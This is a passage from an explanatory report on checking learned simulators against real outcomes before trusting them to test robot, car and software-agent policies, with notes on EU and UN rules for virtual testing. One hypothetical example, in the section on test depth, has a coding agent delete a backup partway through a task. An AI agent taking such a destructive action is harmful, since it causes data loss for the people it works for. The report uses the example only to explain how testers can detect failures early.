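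2. Draw starting states at random from those the policy will meet in use. From each one, run the policy at least 20 times in the simulator and archive the results. Then run it once on the real system.
3. At each depth $h$, take the share of rollouts that have failed by then as the forecast $p_i$ for start $i$. Set $o_i$ to 1 if the real run has failed after the same number of actions, and to 0 otherwise.
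4. Compare the Brier score, the squared error of these probabilities, with that of the base rate $b$, the share of the other real runs that have failed by the same point:

$$\text{skill}_h = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2}{\sum_i (b - o_i)^2}$$

5. Resample the starts many times to get a 95% interval for the skill at each depth. The skill horizon is the last depth before the interval includes zero.

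The tester needs several rollouts from each start because a single rollout can only give a forecast of 0% or 100%, and even a perfect simulator of a random world can then score worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. The tester should also score each band of depths separately, for example failures that first occur between steps 80 and 100. Otherwise, a simulator that predicts only early failures could seem skillful at a depth of 100, because runs that failed at step 10 still count as failures at step 100.

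The base rate of failure is the right reference for judging a simulator's predictions of which starts are dangerous. For its prediction of a new policy's overall failure rate, the reference should be the previous policy's rate, because the new policy's rate isn't known until the real runs.

The number of real failures needed depends on how much skill there is to detect. Let $d_i = (b-o_i)^2 - (p_i-o_i)^2$ be the simulator's advantage over the base rate on one run. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero, the number of runs has to be about

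$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times \text{standard deviation of } d}{\text{mean of } d}\right)^2$$

The next table applies this to invented simulators that are well calibrated and flag some starts as riskier than the rest.

| Overall failure rate | Failure rate in flagged starts | Failure rate in other starts | Skill | Real runs needed | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% (a fifth of starts) | 2.5% | 0.25 | 290 | 29 |
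| 10% | 20% (a fifth of starts) | 7.5% | 0.03 | 1,800 | 180 |
| 2% | 30% (4% of starts) | 0.8% | 0.17 | 2,100 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 30% (0.2% of starts) | 0.04% | 0.18 | 41,000 | 41 |

Thirty to forty real failures are enough to detect a fairly skillful simulator, however rare the failures are, but rarer failures take longer to collect. A robotics team whose policy fails in 10% of trials could collect that many in a few weeks, while a car maker would wait a very long time for 40 crashes.

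Because skill shrinks towards zero near the horizon, a small study will report a shorter horizon than a large one. Buizza and Leutbecher got a shorter horizon for the European weather ensemble when they scored fewer forecasts. A horizon from 300 runs is therefore the depth up to which those runs can demonstrate skill, and the simulator may well have a little skill beyond it.

### Restarting from recorded states

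Weather centres don't let their models run for months on their own output. Several times a day they compare a short forecast with new observations and start the next forecast from a combination of the two, which they call data assimilation. In its simplest form, the new starting value is

$$\text{forecast} + K\,(\text{observation} - \text{forecast}), \qquad K = \frac{\text{forecast variance}}{\text{forecast variance} + \text{observation variance}}$$

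where the variances describe the expected errors. If a simulator predicts that a cup has slipped 3 mm, with an error variance of 4, and a sensor reads 7 mm, with an error variance of 1, then $K$ is 0.8 and the best estimate is 6.2 mm. The estimate's own error variance is 0.8, lower than that of either source.

A tester can replace one long rollout with many short ones that start from states recorded on the real system, as MBPO does for training. This limits how much errors compound, but it doesn't improve the bound on failure probability. Each 20-step stretch of a 200-step task can contain an undetected 1% error, so the ten stretches together can contain the same 10% as one long rollout.

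How often to restart a forecast from the true state depends on how fast its errors grow, and a wrong estimate of that growth can leave the forecast outside its tolerance for much longer. Wang tested this in *Certified World Models* on the chaotic system with 40 variables. The same network made all the forecasts and could receive the true state only a limited number of times. Wang used the horizon law to set the interval between restarts, with growth rates from two different networks. With a nearly correct rate, the forecast was outside its tolerance 10% of the time (the median of 20 repetitions). The other network's rate was several times too high, so the restarts came too early and ran out, and the forecast continued without correction. That forecast was outside its tolerance 63% of the time. The more accurate rate gave better results in all 20 repetitions.

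Measuring the horizon against real outcomes cut the median gap from 52 percentage points to 6 in ten repetitions. A tester with some real recordings can therefore set the interval without knowing the growth rate. Some learned weather models have growth rates that are too low, so they would instead restart too late. In an earlier experiment by Wang with a strict tolerance, the real horizon was only about a twentieth of the calculated one. These results all concern forecast errors in artificial systems, not an agent's failures.

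### Failures that restarts miss

Short rollouts miss a failure that takes longer than one rollout to develop if no recording includes its later stages. For the walker on a slippery floor, twenty thousand 16-step rollouts from the first moments of a walk would have been no better than one at revealing the failure.

One-step rollouts also miss failures that begin in states nobody has recorded. If the arm's old policy always squeezed early, so that no recorded slip exceeds 5 mm, one-step rollouts from its recordings would never start near 8 mm, where a new policy often drops cups. To find those failures, the tester needs either recordings of the new policy or rollouts deep enough to reach such slips, and deeper rollouts accumulate the simulator's errors.

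Harm can come long after its cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that an early mistake in perception or planning may show only after contact, or when few ways to recover remain. A restart late in the task still catches such a failure if the recorded run contains the early mistake. For software agents, the recording must also include everything the mistake affected, such as changed files and the agent's notes. Restoring only the visible conversation could remove the cause of the failure without anyone noticing.

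### How deep does a test have to go?

A long task doesn't necessarily require a long rollout. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the success rates of AI agents on software tasks roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. On that model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks reaches a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds or less.

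If the risk $c$ per step really is constant, the chance of failing within $H$ steps is

$$1 - (1-c)^H$$

and short rollouts are enough to estimate it. A policy that fails in 0.1% of 20-step stretches would fail in about 1% of 200-step tasks. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles with each stretch, 72% of the tasks fail. The two policies look identical in the first 20 steps.

A tester can check whether the failure rate depends on how far the agent is into a task by restarting from states recorded early, midway and late in real tasks and comparing the rates. If they are similar, the rollouts only have to be as deep as the longest delay between a mistake and the resulting harm. Counting an earlier event as the failure sometimes shortens this delay. If a coding agent deletes a backup at its tenth tool call and the loss matters only at the three-hundredth, a tester who counts the deletion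 as the failure needs rollouts only ten calls deep. This works only for causes that the tester knows to look for.

### What regulators require of virtual tests

Regulators of self-driving vehicles have already had to decide how far to trust simulation. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles require a manufacturer to state its simulation's purpose and limits, and to justify how closely it matches reality. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, parameters and structure, work out how this affects the results, and add safety margins accordingly. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests. The latest amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds requirements for automated parking but doesn't change the rules on virtual testing.

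These rules suit conventional simulators better than learned ones. They require manufacturers to identify and calibrate the most critical parameters, which is natural for a parameter such as tyre friction but hard for a network with billions of weights. Other requirements are easy to apply to learned simulators. Manufacturers should compare different modelling approaches where possible, and they must be able to repeat a random simulation exactly, which a video simulator can do if it stores its starting noise.

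The EU also requires yearly reports showing that vehicles on the road perform consistently with their pre-sale assessment. This is the closest the rules come to the way weather forecasts are verified, but it checks the vehicle's safety, not each simulated prediction.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved global rules in June that require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. Not all of the rules are in force yet. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the new UN Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring in use than on fixed tests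 with pass marks.

That leaves much to each authority's judgment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a parallel draft, explains that authorities would assess whether the simulation evidence is suitable and could demand audits or further tests. London, who works for a company that sells driving simulators, adds in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that manufacturers would have to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results, but that the draft sets no accuracy threshold. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unsettled issues in separate UN talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones more widely.

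The EU's rules on virtual testing don't set a maximum length for a simulated drive. A manufacturer could validate its simulator on ten-second braking manoeuvres and then use it for ten-minute journeys, and it would be up to the authority to notice that the validation doesn't cover journeys that long.
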